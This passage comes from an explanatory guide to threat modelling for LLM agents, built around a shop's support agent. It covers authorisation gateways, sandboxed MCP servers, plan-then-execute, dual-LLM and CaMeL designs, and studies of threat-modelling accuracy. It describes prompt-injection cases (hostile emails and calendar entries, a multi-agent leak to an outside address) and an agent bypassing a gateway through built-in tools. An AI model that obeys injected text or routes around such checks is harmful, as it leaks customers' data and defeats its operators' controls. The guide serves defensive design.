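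Scoped credentials limit the agent to little more than the privileges of whoever wrote the email. Refunds are still possible under that limit if the agent can only file a claim, as the customer could on the website, and ordinary code decides whether to pay.

The deciding code should run where the agent can't change it. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway on a separate machine that works as follows:

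1. The user's software signs each message with that user's secret key. The signature covers a timestamp and a single-use number, so nobody can replay an old message.
2. The gateway checks the signature and ties the session to that user.
3. When the agent asks for a tool call, the gateway checks what this user may do, the details of the call (such as the recipient or web address) and how many calls came before it.
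4. It records the decision and allows or refuses the call. It also holds the passwords and keys, and gives access to them only after allowing a call.

An intruder on the agent's machine couldn't steal the payments key or rewrite the rules, because neither is stored there. However, the gateway works only if the agent can't bypass it. When Kodathala left the built-in tools of two agent programs switched on, the model used them to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway. The gateway also can't detect that a correctly identified customer is lying, or that hostile text is steering the agent to do something that customer is allowed to do. Strict rules also sometimes block honest requests, such as a payment to a new recipient in Kodathala's banking tests.

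### Containing the agent and undoing damage

Isolated execution means running the agent, or one of its tools, in a closed-off environment with only the files, connections and secrets it needs. It matters most for third-party tools. Many MCP servers run as ordinary programs on the agent's machine and inherit all of the agent's privileges.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) borrows from Android, where apps declare the permissions they need. Each MCP server gets a list of the files, network addresses and secrets it may use, and a separate program enforces the list. In one example, a Google Maps server looks harmless but assembles a different web address when it runs. A list of permitted addresses blocks the connection to that address even if nobody has recognised the code as malicious.

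The shop's agent needs to reach only the mailbox, the order database, the payments service and the model's supplier. If a library update tried to send the payments key anywhere else, the connection would fail. The control works only if the list of allowed destinations is accurate. Bühler and colleagues generated such lists automatically from source code, and the developers who replied judged 80.9% of them correct, so about one in five needed a change. The owner would also have to add a delivery company's site to the list before the agent could check its tracking page.

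Data can still leave by a permitted route such as email, so the reply tool needs its own rule limiting replies to the address on the customer's account.

Some harm will get past these controls, so it helps if the owner can undo it. Refunds could wait in a queue for a day before any money moves, and the database could mark orders as deleted instead of removing them. The Saga pattern in distributed systems is a general version of this, in which every step has a matching action that compensates for it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) applies it to agents that split a task into planned steps. In the shop, the owner could cancel a queued refund, but no action compensates for an email that has already been sent.

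A queue is particularly useful against accidents. If the owner's instruction about late parcels covers several hundred people instead of a handful, hundreds of entries will appear in the queue before the shop has lost anything. Somebody has to check the queue within the day, though, and honest customers wait a day longer for their money.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a design for running agents under fixed permissions, lists three controls for actions that nobody can undo: user confirmation, cancellation where the tool supports it, and refusing to act when a check fails. The shop's owner could approve every refund above £50, as long as there are few enough requests to read. The owner could manage two a day, but at forty would soon click yes out of habit. Each request should show the order and the delivery record straight from the database, because hostile text may have influenced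 the agent's summary.

The owner can use a log to see which refunds to reverse, though a log prevents nothing by itself. It should hold the email, the tool call and the decision on that call, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. In Kodathala's design, each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. An intruder who could rewrite the whole log could also rebuild the chain, unless the latest fingerprint is also stored elsewhere. The log's main drawback is that it duplicates customers' data, which they may ask the shop to erase. Kodathala encrypts the contents so that the operator can clear them and leave the chain intact.

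### Fixing the plan before reading anything

Even with all these controls, the same model still processes a stranger's email and determines the agent's next action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six designs that change this. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

One of the designs is plan-then-execute. Their example is an assistant whose user asks it to send today's schedule to a boss, John Doe:

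1. Before reading anything else, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls: read today's calendar, then send an email to John Doe's address.
2. The agent carries out the calls in that order.
3. The calendar's contents go into the body of the email, but they can't add a call or remove one.

Someone who plants a hostile calendar entry can still change what the email says, but they can't make the assistant delete files or write to a different person.

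Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, argue that web agents should work this way by default, with a complete program instead of a list. The program can contain branches, such as "if the search finds nothing, stop". Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built such an agent, Baya. Its model writes a Python program from a description of the website's functions and tests it on simulated responses. A separate engine then runs the program on the live site. If the program fails, the model receives only restricted error information, because a full error report could carry an attacker's text back to the planning stage.

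Piet and colleagues distinguish control-flow hijacking, where an attacker makes the agent do something outside its task, from outcome manipulation, where the agent does its task but gets a result the attacker wants. A fixed program prevents only hijacking. Foerster and colleagues show how an attacker can make a program take a particular one of its existing branches, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice, which the agent clicks. In the shop, a customer who falsely reports a lost parcel sends the program into its lost-parcel branch. The program should therefore also check a fact that the customer doesn't control, such as the delivery company's record.

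Some tasks don't allow a fixed plan, such as Piet and colleagues' example of a request to read one's emails and complete every action item in them. The shop's agent seems to have the same kind of task, but a developer can write its programs in advance. One program answers questions about an order, another files a refund claim, and everything else goes to the owner. The content of an email can then affect which program runs, but can't add a new one. Online shops suit this approach, since *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) finds that planning everything in advance works best on highly structured sites and gives standard e-commerce platforms as an example.

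Piet and colleagues hand-labelled 860 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, to find out how many web tasks can be done with a fixed program. They judged that an ordinary program could do 81% of them and that the other 19% also needed a model to interpret some text. None required a new plan partway through. These figures assume that every site offers a complete and well-documented set of functions. On WebArena's forum site, the existing functions supported only 33% of the tasks. The tasks are also requests that a user has already spelled out, so the share that can be done with a fixed program is probably lower for a support inbox.

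A fixed program can't improvise. If a customer leaves a digit out of an order number, an ordinary agent might search by name instead, while a fixed program finds nothing and stops unless its author planned for the mistake. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) calls one-shot plans inherently brittle and recommends letting a model revise them during the task. But if that model reads what the tools returned, hostile text can influence the new plan, and the agent loses the protection of a fixed program. Piet and colleagues offer safer options. The agent can stop and report the error, or make a new plan using only an error code and the user's clarification. It can also switch to ordinary step-by-step operation, but only with the user's consent and with reduced privileges. For the shop, passing the email to the owner is simpler than any of these.

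### Splitting the work between two models

Even with fixed programs, something has to read the email and find the order number. In 2023 Willison proposed using two models for this, a design known as the dual LLM pattern. In the shop it would work like this:

1. A privileged model, which can call tools, receives the owner's instructions. It never sees the email.
2. It asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to find the order number in the email.
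3. Ordinary software stores the answer under a label such as `$ORDER`.
4. The privileged model asks for the details of `$ORDER` without seeing what the label stands for.
5. The software puts in the real value when it runs the call.

An email that says "refund every order" can still fool the quarantined model, but that model has no refund tool, and its answer never reaches the model that has one.

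The shop can tighten this by restricting the form of the answer. If the software accepts only eight digits for the order number, and only "lost", "broken" or "other" for the complaint, the answer can't contain an instruction. The shop can also remove the email before a model writes the reply, a design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call context minimisation. A customer then can't talk the model into promising a discount, but the model also can't answer a second question in the same email.

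Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding a gap in the dual design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes, but a hostile line in them makes it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

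### Tracking where data came from

DeepMind's solution is a system called CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"). It keeps the two models and adds a record of where every piece of data came from. For a question about an order, the privileged model might write this program:

```
email  = read_email(message)
number = quarantined_model("Find the order number", email)
order  = find_order(number)
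send_reply(recipient=email.sender, body=order.summary)
```

The program then goes through these steps:

1. A special interpreter, the software that runs the program, executes it line by line. It attaches two kinds of tag to each value, which *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of the system, describes as the value's sources and its permitted readers.
2. The tags follow the data. `number` comes from `email`, so it carries the same untrusted source. `order` comes from the database, where the shop has specified that only the customer who placed an order may read it.
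3. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy. The policy for `send_reply` could be that the recipient must be a permitted reader of everything in the body.

Suppose a stranger's email quotes someone else's order number. The program runs normally until the last line, where the interpreter detects that the stranger isn't a permitted reader and either blocks the reply or prompts the owner. The dual design alone would have sent the reply. A similar policy for refunds could require the payee to come from the payment record, never from an email.

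*CaMeLoT* adds a check before the program runs. This check can verify rules about the order of steps, for example that the program never issues a refund before looking at the delivery record.

CaMeL also needs someone to write its policies and keep them up to date, which worries Willison because he finds such rules difficult himself. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that enforcing policies roughly halved CaMeL's usefulness on a set of banking tasks. It also describes a weakness in CaMeL's error recovery. When a program fails, the next attempt starts with clean tags, even though error messages from the failed attempt influenced it. Baya's restricted error reports address the same danger.

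The shop probably doesn't need a general system of this kind. With three or four standard programs, a developer can write the few necessary checks as ordinary code. CaMeL makes more sense for a personal assistant, whose user might ask for anything.

### Which controls to choose first

A team can put off some of these controls much longer than others, depending on how many other parts of the system have to change with the control and whether the control needs information the system would not otherwise have kept. The table lists the controls from easiest to hardest to add late. The order is a judgement based on those two factors, not a measurement.

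| Control | What adding it late involves |
|---|---|
| Spending limit | Setting one number in the payments service |
| Isolated execution and connection limits | Wrapping them around the running program, after finding out which connections ordinary work uses |
| Owner's approval | Changing the refund code so that a request can wait half-finished |
| Log | Little work, but it covers only what happens from then on |
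| Narrow tools | Rewriting each tool, and everything that relies on the broad version |
| Authorisation on another machine | Sending every call through one place and removing all other keys and tools |
| Separate identities | Passing the customer's identity through every call, record and permission |
| Reversible storage | Changing how every program reads, overwrites and deletes data |
| Data provenance | Labelling data where it enters and keeping the label through every later step |

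A spending limit is easy to add later because no other part of the shop's system has to change. Isolation is nearly as easy, and Bühler and colleagues isolated MCP servers without modifying them. Narrow tools are moderately hard to add, because a tool gets harder to replace as more of the system uses it. Replacing the lookup tool takes an afternoon when only the agent calls it, but much longer once the website and the monthly accounts depend on it too.

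Separate identities are hard to add because so much else depends on the shared password. Creating a new database account takes minutes, but restricting it to one customer's orders is harder because every order needs a reliable link to a customer and every call has to specify which customer it is for. Old records also don't show whether the website or the agent changed them.

Adding reversible storage late can't recover data the system has already overwritten. The shop must also change every existing query to skip orders marked as deleted, or cancelled orders will reappear in the sales figures. Nightly backups are a cheap partial substitute that the shop can start at any time, but restoring one loses any genuine orders placed since it was made.

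Provenance comes last because losing the tags at any one step makes them unreliable. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) observes that tags disappear once a value enters a model's conversation, for instance through a summary. An agent that puts everything into one prompt has no place to keep them, so its builders would first have to separate planning from reading. CaMeL also needs its own interpreter, so a team adopting it would have to replace the core of its agent.

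Some controls that are hard to add later take little work on the first day. The shop could give the agent its own database account and store customers' delivery notes in a separate field from staff notes. If both share a field for two years, nobody will be able to tell afterwards which notes customers wrote.

### Checking the controls and reopening the threat model

The last of the four questions is whether the team did a good enough job. The team can test a structural control without the model by having a developer make the worst calls by hand: a refund of £500, two refunds for one order, a lookup of another customer's order, and a connection to an unknown address. Each call should fail every time, and any that succeeds is a bug to fix before release. The team should also try to get around the control, given what happened when Kodathala left the built-in tools on.

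Controls that depend on a model's judgement or a person's attention succeed only some of the time, so they need many trials, including adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. To test the approval step, a colleague could add a few plainly wrong refunds to the requests the owner reviews during a trial week. Tests should also cover accidents, for example by running the agent with last month's copy of the database or a slow payments service. Someone should also restore a backup once to see whether it works.

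Piet and colleagues point out that a person or another program can also inspect a fixed program in advance, because the whole program exists before it reads any untrusted text. This check isn't possible for an agent that chooses each step as it goes, because there is no complete plan to inspect.

The threat model should record each control, its test and the loss that is still possible with the control in place. If refunds are limited to £300 a day and the owner reads the log once a week, the shop could lose up to £2,100 to wrongful refunds before anyone notices. If that is too much, the owner can lower the limit or read the log more often.

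The answer holds only as long as the system stays the same. A team should reopen the threat model when a change affects what the agent can reach or who can write the text it reads, or when it undermines an assumption behind a control. For the shop, that includes:

- **A new tool.** Replies go only to the address on the customer's account. If the agent gains a tool for changing that address, a hostile email could change it first and then ask for the data.
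- **A new data source.** Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the reference material of a customer-service chatbot low-risk because the company writes it, but they assume it contains no product reviews. Adding reviews would let any reviewer put text in front of the model.
- **A new model.** The agent's authority stays the same, so the hand-made calls should still fail. Results that depended on the old model no longer apply, and Kodathala found that models refused between 38% and 100% of the same attacks. A different supplier also means that customers' data goes to a different company.
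- **A new permission.** Raising the daily limit to £3,000 for December multiplies the accepted loss by ten.
- **A change by someone else.** Bühler and colleagues describe MCP servers that behave well until users trust them and then insert hostile instructions into a tool's description. The shop could save each description when it approves a tool and compare it before every use.

Rewording the agent's greeting doesn't belong on the list, though rerunning the tests afterwards is sensible.

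Connecting a second agent belongs on the list, even if both agents are secure on their own. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL, without extra policies on data. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. The researchers hid an instruction in the database, and the first two agents correctly handled it as data. The coordinator then put its summary of the applicants into a request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as an instruction from its user. The third agent sent the summary to the right colleague and also to an outside address.

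Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels. If the shop connected its agent to a wholesaler's ordering agent, it would need to add that link to its diagram as a new trust boundary and check which parts of each message the other agent treats as instructions.

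## How well threat modelling finds threats

The shop's controls and tests cover only the threats on its list. If nobody thought of the delivery note as a route for an attack, the shop has no control or test for it. Researchers have measured how complete and accurate such lists are, mostly by giving several teams the same system and marking their work. The systems were a news publisher's website, a home monitoring system, an app that updates vehicle software, a city's networks and two routine tasks in software development. None of them was an AI agent, so the results give an idea of how well people do threat modelling in general, but not of how many of an agent's threats a team would find.

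### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of listed threats that are real, and recall is the share of real threats that are listed. Suppose the shop's agent faces 40 real threats. The team lists 20 threats, of which 16 are real and 4 could never happen, such as false memories planted in an agent that has no memory. Its precision is 16/20, or 80%, and its recall is 16/40, or 40%. In general:

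- precision = correct threats / (correct threats + incorrect threats)
- recall = correct threats / (correct threats + missed threats)

Low recall is usually a more serious problem than low precision, because a missed threat gets no control. An incorrect threat wastes some time, but somebody will probably notice the mistake when they try to design a control for it.

Recall is also harder to measure than precision. An expert can check precision by crossing out the mistakes in a list of threats, but checking recall requires a complete list of the real threats to a working system, which nobody has. Researchers use a reference list drawn up by experts instead, so any threat those experts overlooked can't be counted as missed.

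### How much STRIDE teams miss

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) measured precision and recall with 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams applied STRIDE to a digital publishing system with no logins, logs or encryption. They had three lectures, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home. Two experts marked the reports separately and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats they reviewed.

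Average precision was 81% and average recall was 36%, so a typical list was mostly correct but missed most of the threats. Recall varied widely between teams. One found 53 of the 55 threats that applied to its part of the system, while another found 8 of 60. Two strong teams pulled up the average, and the median recall, calculated from each team's counts, was about 26%.

Teams spent 25 hours on average, about half of it writing up, and those that spent longer did not find more threats. The students rated the method as easy or moderately difficult, and most did not know how much they had missed. Teams that found the search for threats harder tended to find more of them. A team therefore shouldn't rely much on its own impression when it answers the last of the four questions, whether it did a good enough job.

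The reference list was a catalogue of threats from a book on STRIDE, and a team got credit for a threat if it gave one example anywhere in the system. A team that mentioned eavesdropping on one connection didn't have to repeat it for the others. This was a sensible way to save work, since listing every threat for every element would have produced 214 entries on average. But it would be a generous way to grade an agent's threat model. In the shop, a customer's address could leak through a reply or through the log, and the two leaks need different controls.

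The catalogue also covers only what a malicious person might do, so a team could score 100% and still miss every failure that involves no attacker, such as refunds based on last month's copy of the order database.

In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the system with logins and permissions. Precision was 76% and recall 31%, so low recall wasn't limited to the system without protection. But only one expert marked these reports, and four teams are too few for firm conclusions.

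Professionals might do better than students. Tuma and Mbaka (2022), in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, note that experts cover STRIDE's six kinds of threat more evenly, while non-experts concentrate on tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. But Scandariato and colleagues' students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who reportedly had at most two hours.

### Comparing versions of STRIDE

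The STRIDE table for the shop covered one element at a time, which is called STRIDE per element. STRIDE per interaction instead covers each exchange between elements, such as the agent sending a refund request to the payments service. It seems better suited to agents, because much of the danger lies in what passes between their parts.

*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compared the two approaches on a home monitoring system. It repeated an earlier experiment that had 110 students, this time with 45 students who worked mostly in pairs for about two hours.

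| Average precision | Per element | Per interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 62% | 58% |
| Replication | 40% | 43% |

Neither experiment found a significant difference in precision. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two approaches were equivalent, meaning that their precision differed by no more than five percentage points, but couldn't show that they were. It is therefore unclear from these data which approach is more precise. Mbaka and Tuma report that the original experiment found a significant difference in recall, but they give no figures for it and did not measure recall themselves.

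Precision in the replication was low partly because Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as incorrect if the students left out its description or the assumption behind it. One team submitted 70 threats, of which 63 were incorrect by these rules.

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, worked with far fewer people but chose experienced ones. Seven participants from the automotive industry, one of them a trainee, formed two teams and had six hours to analyse a phone app that updates the software in a vehicle. A team of three used STRIDE per element, and a team of four used eSTRIDE. In eSTRIDE, a team first identifies the most important assets and their existing protection, then follows those assets through the diagram and looks only for threats to them. In the shop, this would mean starting with payments and customers' addresses.

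| | STRIDE | eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Threats listed | 27 | 13 |
| Correct | 12 | 13 |
| Too vague to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Correct and high priority | 4 | 8 |

The eSTRIDE team found all four of the STRIDE team's high-priority threats and four more, but it missed six medium- and low-priority threats that the STRIDE team found. The STRIDE team finished about an hour early, so it could perhaps have found more. Only one team used each method, so the difference may have come from the people and not the method. Still, the result fits the common-sense idea that a team should examine the most valuable things first if it can't examine everything.

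One of the vague entries read: "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The eSTRIDE team described the same threat by specifying which data an attacker could collect and how they could use it. Tuma and colleagues left vague entries out of their calculation, which gave both teams a precision of 100%. If they had counted these entries as incorrect, as Mbaka and Tuma did with incomplete entries, the STRIDE team's precision would have been 44%. Readers therefore can't compare precision figures from different studies without checking how the researchers treated such entries.

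### Estimating what a list has missed

A team without a reference list can still get a rough idea of its recall if two people make separate lists. Suppose one employee of the shop finds 12 real threats, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second employee found half of the first one's threats. If that employee found half of all the threats, the total is about 20. Together the two employees listed 16, so about 4 are missing. The general formula is:

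estimated total = (threats on list A × threats on list B) / threats on both lists

Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that the two people work independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. In practice, people tend to notice the same obvious threats. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the shop should treat 20 as a likely minimum.

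The two automotive teams had six correct threats in common, so the formula gives a total of 12 × 13 / 6, or 26 threats. Each team would then have found about half of them. This estimate is very rough, partly because the two methods, by design, directed the teams to different parts of the system.

A second list probably improves recall as well as measuring it. Scandariato and colleagues found no particular threats that the teams kept forgetting in the two categories with the most misses. The teams seemed to be overwhelmed by the number of threats and to miss different ones. If so, a second person working separately should catch some of the threats the first person missed. Extra hours from the same team apparently did not have this effect.

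### Whether finding threats changes outcomes

A better list of threats is useful only if somebody acts on it. The third year of the STRIDE study offers a little evidence about this, because the four teams wrote security requirements before and after their analysis. Beforehand, every team assumed that some kind of login existed, although the assignment had asked them to specify it. Afterwards, they called for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring for suspicious login attempts. Some of the improvement could have come from doing the task a second time, and the study had no comparison group that repeated it without STRIDE.

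Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, in *The Battle for New York*, followed people defending real systems. In 2017 they taught threat modelling to 25 volunteers at New York City Cyber Command, the organisation that protects the city government's networks. None of the participants had applied threat modelling before. They learned a method adapted from military planning called Center of Gravity, which works like this:

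1. Identify the asset on which the participant's work most depends, such as a firewall.
2. List what that asset must be able to do and what it needs in order to do it.
3. Work out how each of those needs could fail, whether through an attack or an accident.
4. Work out who or what could cause each failure, and write a plan to prevent it.

Participants had an hour of teaching and then applied the method to their own jobs, which took 37 minutes on average. They proposed 147 defences. They said a third were new, 31% would improve something the organisation already had, and the rest were already in place. Two of the organisation's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats they described, and that 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately.

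A month later, 20 participants said they regularly used threat modelling in their work. Over 120 days, the defences that the organisation adopted from their plans blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and led to the repair of three vulnerabilities in public web servers.

The classroom studies don't have practical results like these. Stevens and colleagues could also credit the results to the new defences, because the organisation had installed them where it previously had no coverage. But they can't show that staff needed threat modelling to think of those defences. They compared participants' answers before and after the training, but had no control group and tested no other method. Twenty-five security staff who spent two hours discussing weaknesses in any organised way might have come up with many of the same ideas. Seven participants described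 the method as a restructured version of defensive concepts they already knew.

The number of blocked attempts is also not a number of prevented losses, since some of the attempts might have failed anyway.

The participants analysed systems already in use, so every defence they added was retrofitted. The study is therefore encouraging for a team that has already released its agent without a threat model. It provides no evidence on whether threat modelling before release would have worked better.

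Some findings had little to do with software. Four participants realised that their work relied too heavily on personal relationships with other departments, which could disappear when people left. A data-flow diagram would probably not reveal this. The equivalent weakness in the shop might be that only one employee knows how to cancel a queued refund.

### Language models as assistants

People often miss threats, so some ask a language model to suggest more. The Shostack + Friends Blog post *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service* says people are constantly experimenting with this, and recommends both curiosity and caution. A model can produce a long list in seconds, which could raise recall. But it may also invent threats, in which case precision depends on whether reviewers can tell which ones are real.

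In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) designed an experiment to test whether these two aids help people tell real threats from invented ones. Each participant reads about two tasks: updating shared code on GitHub, a site for storing code, and deploying a program on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. For each task, the participant sees five real threats and five invented by the researchers, and must pick out the real ones. Some participants can ask a language model about each threat, some get a data-flow diagram, some get both and some get neither.

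To try out the design, Mbaka and Tuma ran a pilot with 41 students and GPT-3.5, a model that is now several generations old. The averages for each group were:

| Help provided | Real threats selected, out of 10 | Invented threats selected, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Model | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Model and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 |

Students with access to the model selected more real threats and also more invented ones. Those who had only the model mostly just selected more threats, and were hardly better at telling real from invented than students with no help. Those who had both the model and the diagram selected almost as many invented threats as real ones. All the students with access to the model accepted its first answer, and nearly all of them had little or no security experience.

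The pilot had only about ten students in each group, and its error rates can't be applied to current models. The students' willingness to accept the first answer is more worrying, because a better model wouldn't necessarily change it. A model that is usually right might even make people check less. However, the students were beginners, so the pilot is weak evidence about how experienced staff would behave.

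The model in the pilot also checked only threats that someone else had written, so the pilot didn't measure how many it could find by itself.

The scores depend on a distinction between real and invented threats that is not always clear. In one invented threat, an attacker without privileges submits code to a shared repository. Mbaka and Tuma explain that GitHub lets owners set rules that prevent this, but the rules protect only repositories whose owners have set them. A model or person that doesn't know how a system is configured can easily misjudge such a threat.

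Mbaka and Tuma planned to run the full experiment with practitioners, comparing no help, a model, and a model with a diagram. Searches for the results found only the plan.

Until there is better evidence, the shop's staff could write their own list of threats first and then use a model to look for missing ones. For each threat the model adds, they should write down the tool and data involved and the steps that would lead to harm. The automotive study gives some reason to think this would help, since the team that worked out detailed attack scenarios ended up with no vague entries. The staff should also check each addition against the shop's actual settings. For example, if the model's list includes a customer having a refund sent to a stranger's card, the owner can test that by trying to make the refund by hand.

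## Why functions are built before controls

The shop's owner has to set aside time to find threats. Suppose a developer is available for two weeks. A working refund tool saves the staff hours of work from its first day, while nobody will notice a separate database account for the agent until something goes wrong. The developer has economic reasons to build the refund tool first, and some practical ones too.

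### The economics of shipping first

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson blamed insecure systems at least as much on bad incentives as on poor technology. His argument starts from three features of software markets. A product is often worth more to each user when more people use it. The first copy is expensive to make, but further copies cost almost nothing. Switching to a rival is also costly for customers. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant firm, so a company gains a lot by arriving early. In many such markets, Anderson considered the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational.

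Builders also often don't pay for the losses that insecurity causes. Anderson's example is fraud at cash machines. When a US customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

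Buyers could correct this by paying more for secure products, but they usually can't tell which ones are secure. Anderson borrows an example from the used car market, in which 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each, 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain for sale and the price falls to $1,000. A company that spends months restricting its agent is in a similar position to the owner of a good car, because a sales demonstration looks much the same with or without the restrictions.

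The argument best fits companies that sell agents to others. If such an agent leaks a client's records, the seller loses some reputation, while the client and its customers bear most of the harm. The shop built its agent for its own use, so it isn't rushing to win market share, and wrongful refunds come out of its own money. Its customers would still bear much of the harm if their addresses leaked. Anderson's reasoning therefore predicts that the owner will cap refunds before protecting customers' data.

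Anderson was also sceptical about shipping first and fixing bugs as they turn up. He imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker tests for 1,000 hours a year and a defender for 10 million hours. In one year:

- the attacker finds 1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 bug
- the defender finds about 1,000,000 × 10,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 10,000 bugs
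- the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is about 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 1%

Anderson's paper gives figures of 100,000 bugs and 10% for the defender, but his assumptions lead to the lower figures used here, which strengthen his point. The defender does 10,000 times as much testing as the attacker and still probably misses the one bug the attacker finds. The model exaggerates the problem if some bugs are easier to find than others, because both sides will then tend to find the same ones.

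He mentions two ways out that matter for agents. One fix may remove a whole class of bugs, or the part that security depends on may be small enough to check completely. The refund limit in the payments service has both advantages. Shipping first is therefore less dangerous for a team that will later add controls like this than for one that plans to block each attack as it appears.

### What a team learns only from use

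Even a team that would bear the costs of a security failure itself has a reason to build first, because it doesn't know what people will ask of an agent until they use it. The shop could spend a week on refund controls, then find that nearly every customer only wants to know where a parcel is, and drop the refund tool. Early controls can also be put in the wrong place. For example, the shop might filter incoming email when the hostile text arrives in delivery notes.

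This is a good reason to delay some controls. The right daily refund limit depends on how many genuine claims come in, and the owner can't sensibly choose which requests need approval until some have arrived. Other controls don't depend on usage. The agent will never need to delete orders, whatever customers ask, and it should have its own database account. Separate identities like this are also among the hardest controls to add later, so the case for delaying them is especially weak.

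Adding the controls later also depends on somebody coming back to do it. Once the agent works, the same developer has to choose between building the next function and adding the refund controls, which again look like work with no visible result.

A team can learn from real use without giving the agent full authority. For the first month, the shop's agent could draft refunds for the staff to send. The owner would see the real requests and the agent's mistakes before any refunds went out automatically.

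### The reasons agent developers give

Both arguments are general, whereas *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports what developers say about their own work on agents. It draws on interviews with 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, all of whom had worked on agents for real users. Customer support and information technology were the most common areas, with seven developers each.

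Before the interview, each developer filled in a questionnaire about the product and the risks that applied to it. The interview took about an hour. Developers ranked five of those risks and explained the order. They then chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce, and mapped its causes, its consequences and the controls against each. The researchers coded the transcripts by theme and counted how many developers raised each one. These were the obstacles to working on risks:

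| Obstacle | Developers, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Controls add engineering cost | 22 |
| Limited ownership of the risk | 15 |
| Controls make the agent perform less well | 12 |
| Business priorities compete | 10 |
| Time pressure | 9 |
| Extra checks cost time and computing | 6 |
| Other teams have different priorities | 6 |

The most common obstacle was the work involved. Developers had to add rules for prompts, tool access, memory and communication to systems that were already complex, and then maintain those rules as new attacks appeared. They would face this work even in a market with perfect incentives.

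The ownership problem is closer to Anderson's cash machines. One developer's agent depended on a tool from another team, and that team's code contained a vulnerability. The other team in effect did not treat fixing it as a priority, so the agent's developers had to look for a workaround. The people who could fix the problem were not the ones who would suffer from it, even though they all worked for the same company.

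Loss of performance is harder to dismiss, because many controls work by limiting what makes the agent useful. One developer complained that an agent loses value with every restriction on its tools. The shop's agent would be safer if it could only file refund claims, not pay them, but this would leave more work for the staff.

Developers paid attention to risks that threatened the product. When they ranked risks, 14 considered the quality of the agent's work, 13 considered whether people would use it, 12 considered failures after release, and 11 considered legal or regulatory consequences. One developer put off the risk of the agent exploiting users' trust until much later in the product's schedule.

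Some people gave a risk lower priority because the fix looked easy. That is reasonable if someone then makes the fix, but otherwise a problem such as a shared database password can remain for years.

Fifteen of the developers had restricted their agents to more predictable actions or outputs, nine had limited access to data and tools, and seven required people to confirm or revise what the agent did. But thirteen said that agents were too new for mature controls to exist, and ten had trouble assessing the risks. Seventeen worried that controls behaved inconsistently, often because the controls relied on another language model. Developers who doubt that a control will work have less reason to delay a release to add it.

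These counts leave out developers who were affected by something but didn't mention it, so the other 26 may also have been short of time. All 35 worked for one company, which had an AI ethics board and its own governance software. Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already dealt with agent risks, and those people are probably more aware of risks than most. Nobody checked the order in which the teams had built functions and controls. The interviews are therefore good evidence of why developers put off controls, but not of how often they do.

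### What agents in use look like

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) cover many more organisations in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, of whom 86 worked on agents already in production or in a pilot. In the interviews, teams put the quality and correctness of agent output ahead of security.

The survey is weaker evidence than the interviews that security took second place. Twenty-nine respondents ranked five groups of challenges by difficulty, and 38% put technical performance, which includes reliability, first. Pan and colleagues cite the fourth place of "Compliance and User Trust" as a sign that security was secondary, but that group covers privacy, regulation and users' confidence. Defence against attacks was part of a higher-ranked group, on integrating and testing systems. Respondents may also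 consider a challenge important even if they rank it low for difficulty.

The stakes were often high, since 69% of the agents in a similarly small part of the survey retrieved confidential or sensitive data. Yet many teams had limited their agents' authority from the start, mainly to make them reliable:

- Six of the interviewed teams let their agents read but not change anything.
- Three ran them in a sandbox or a simulated copy of the real system.
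- One put its own restricted interface between the agent and the company's tools.
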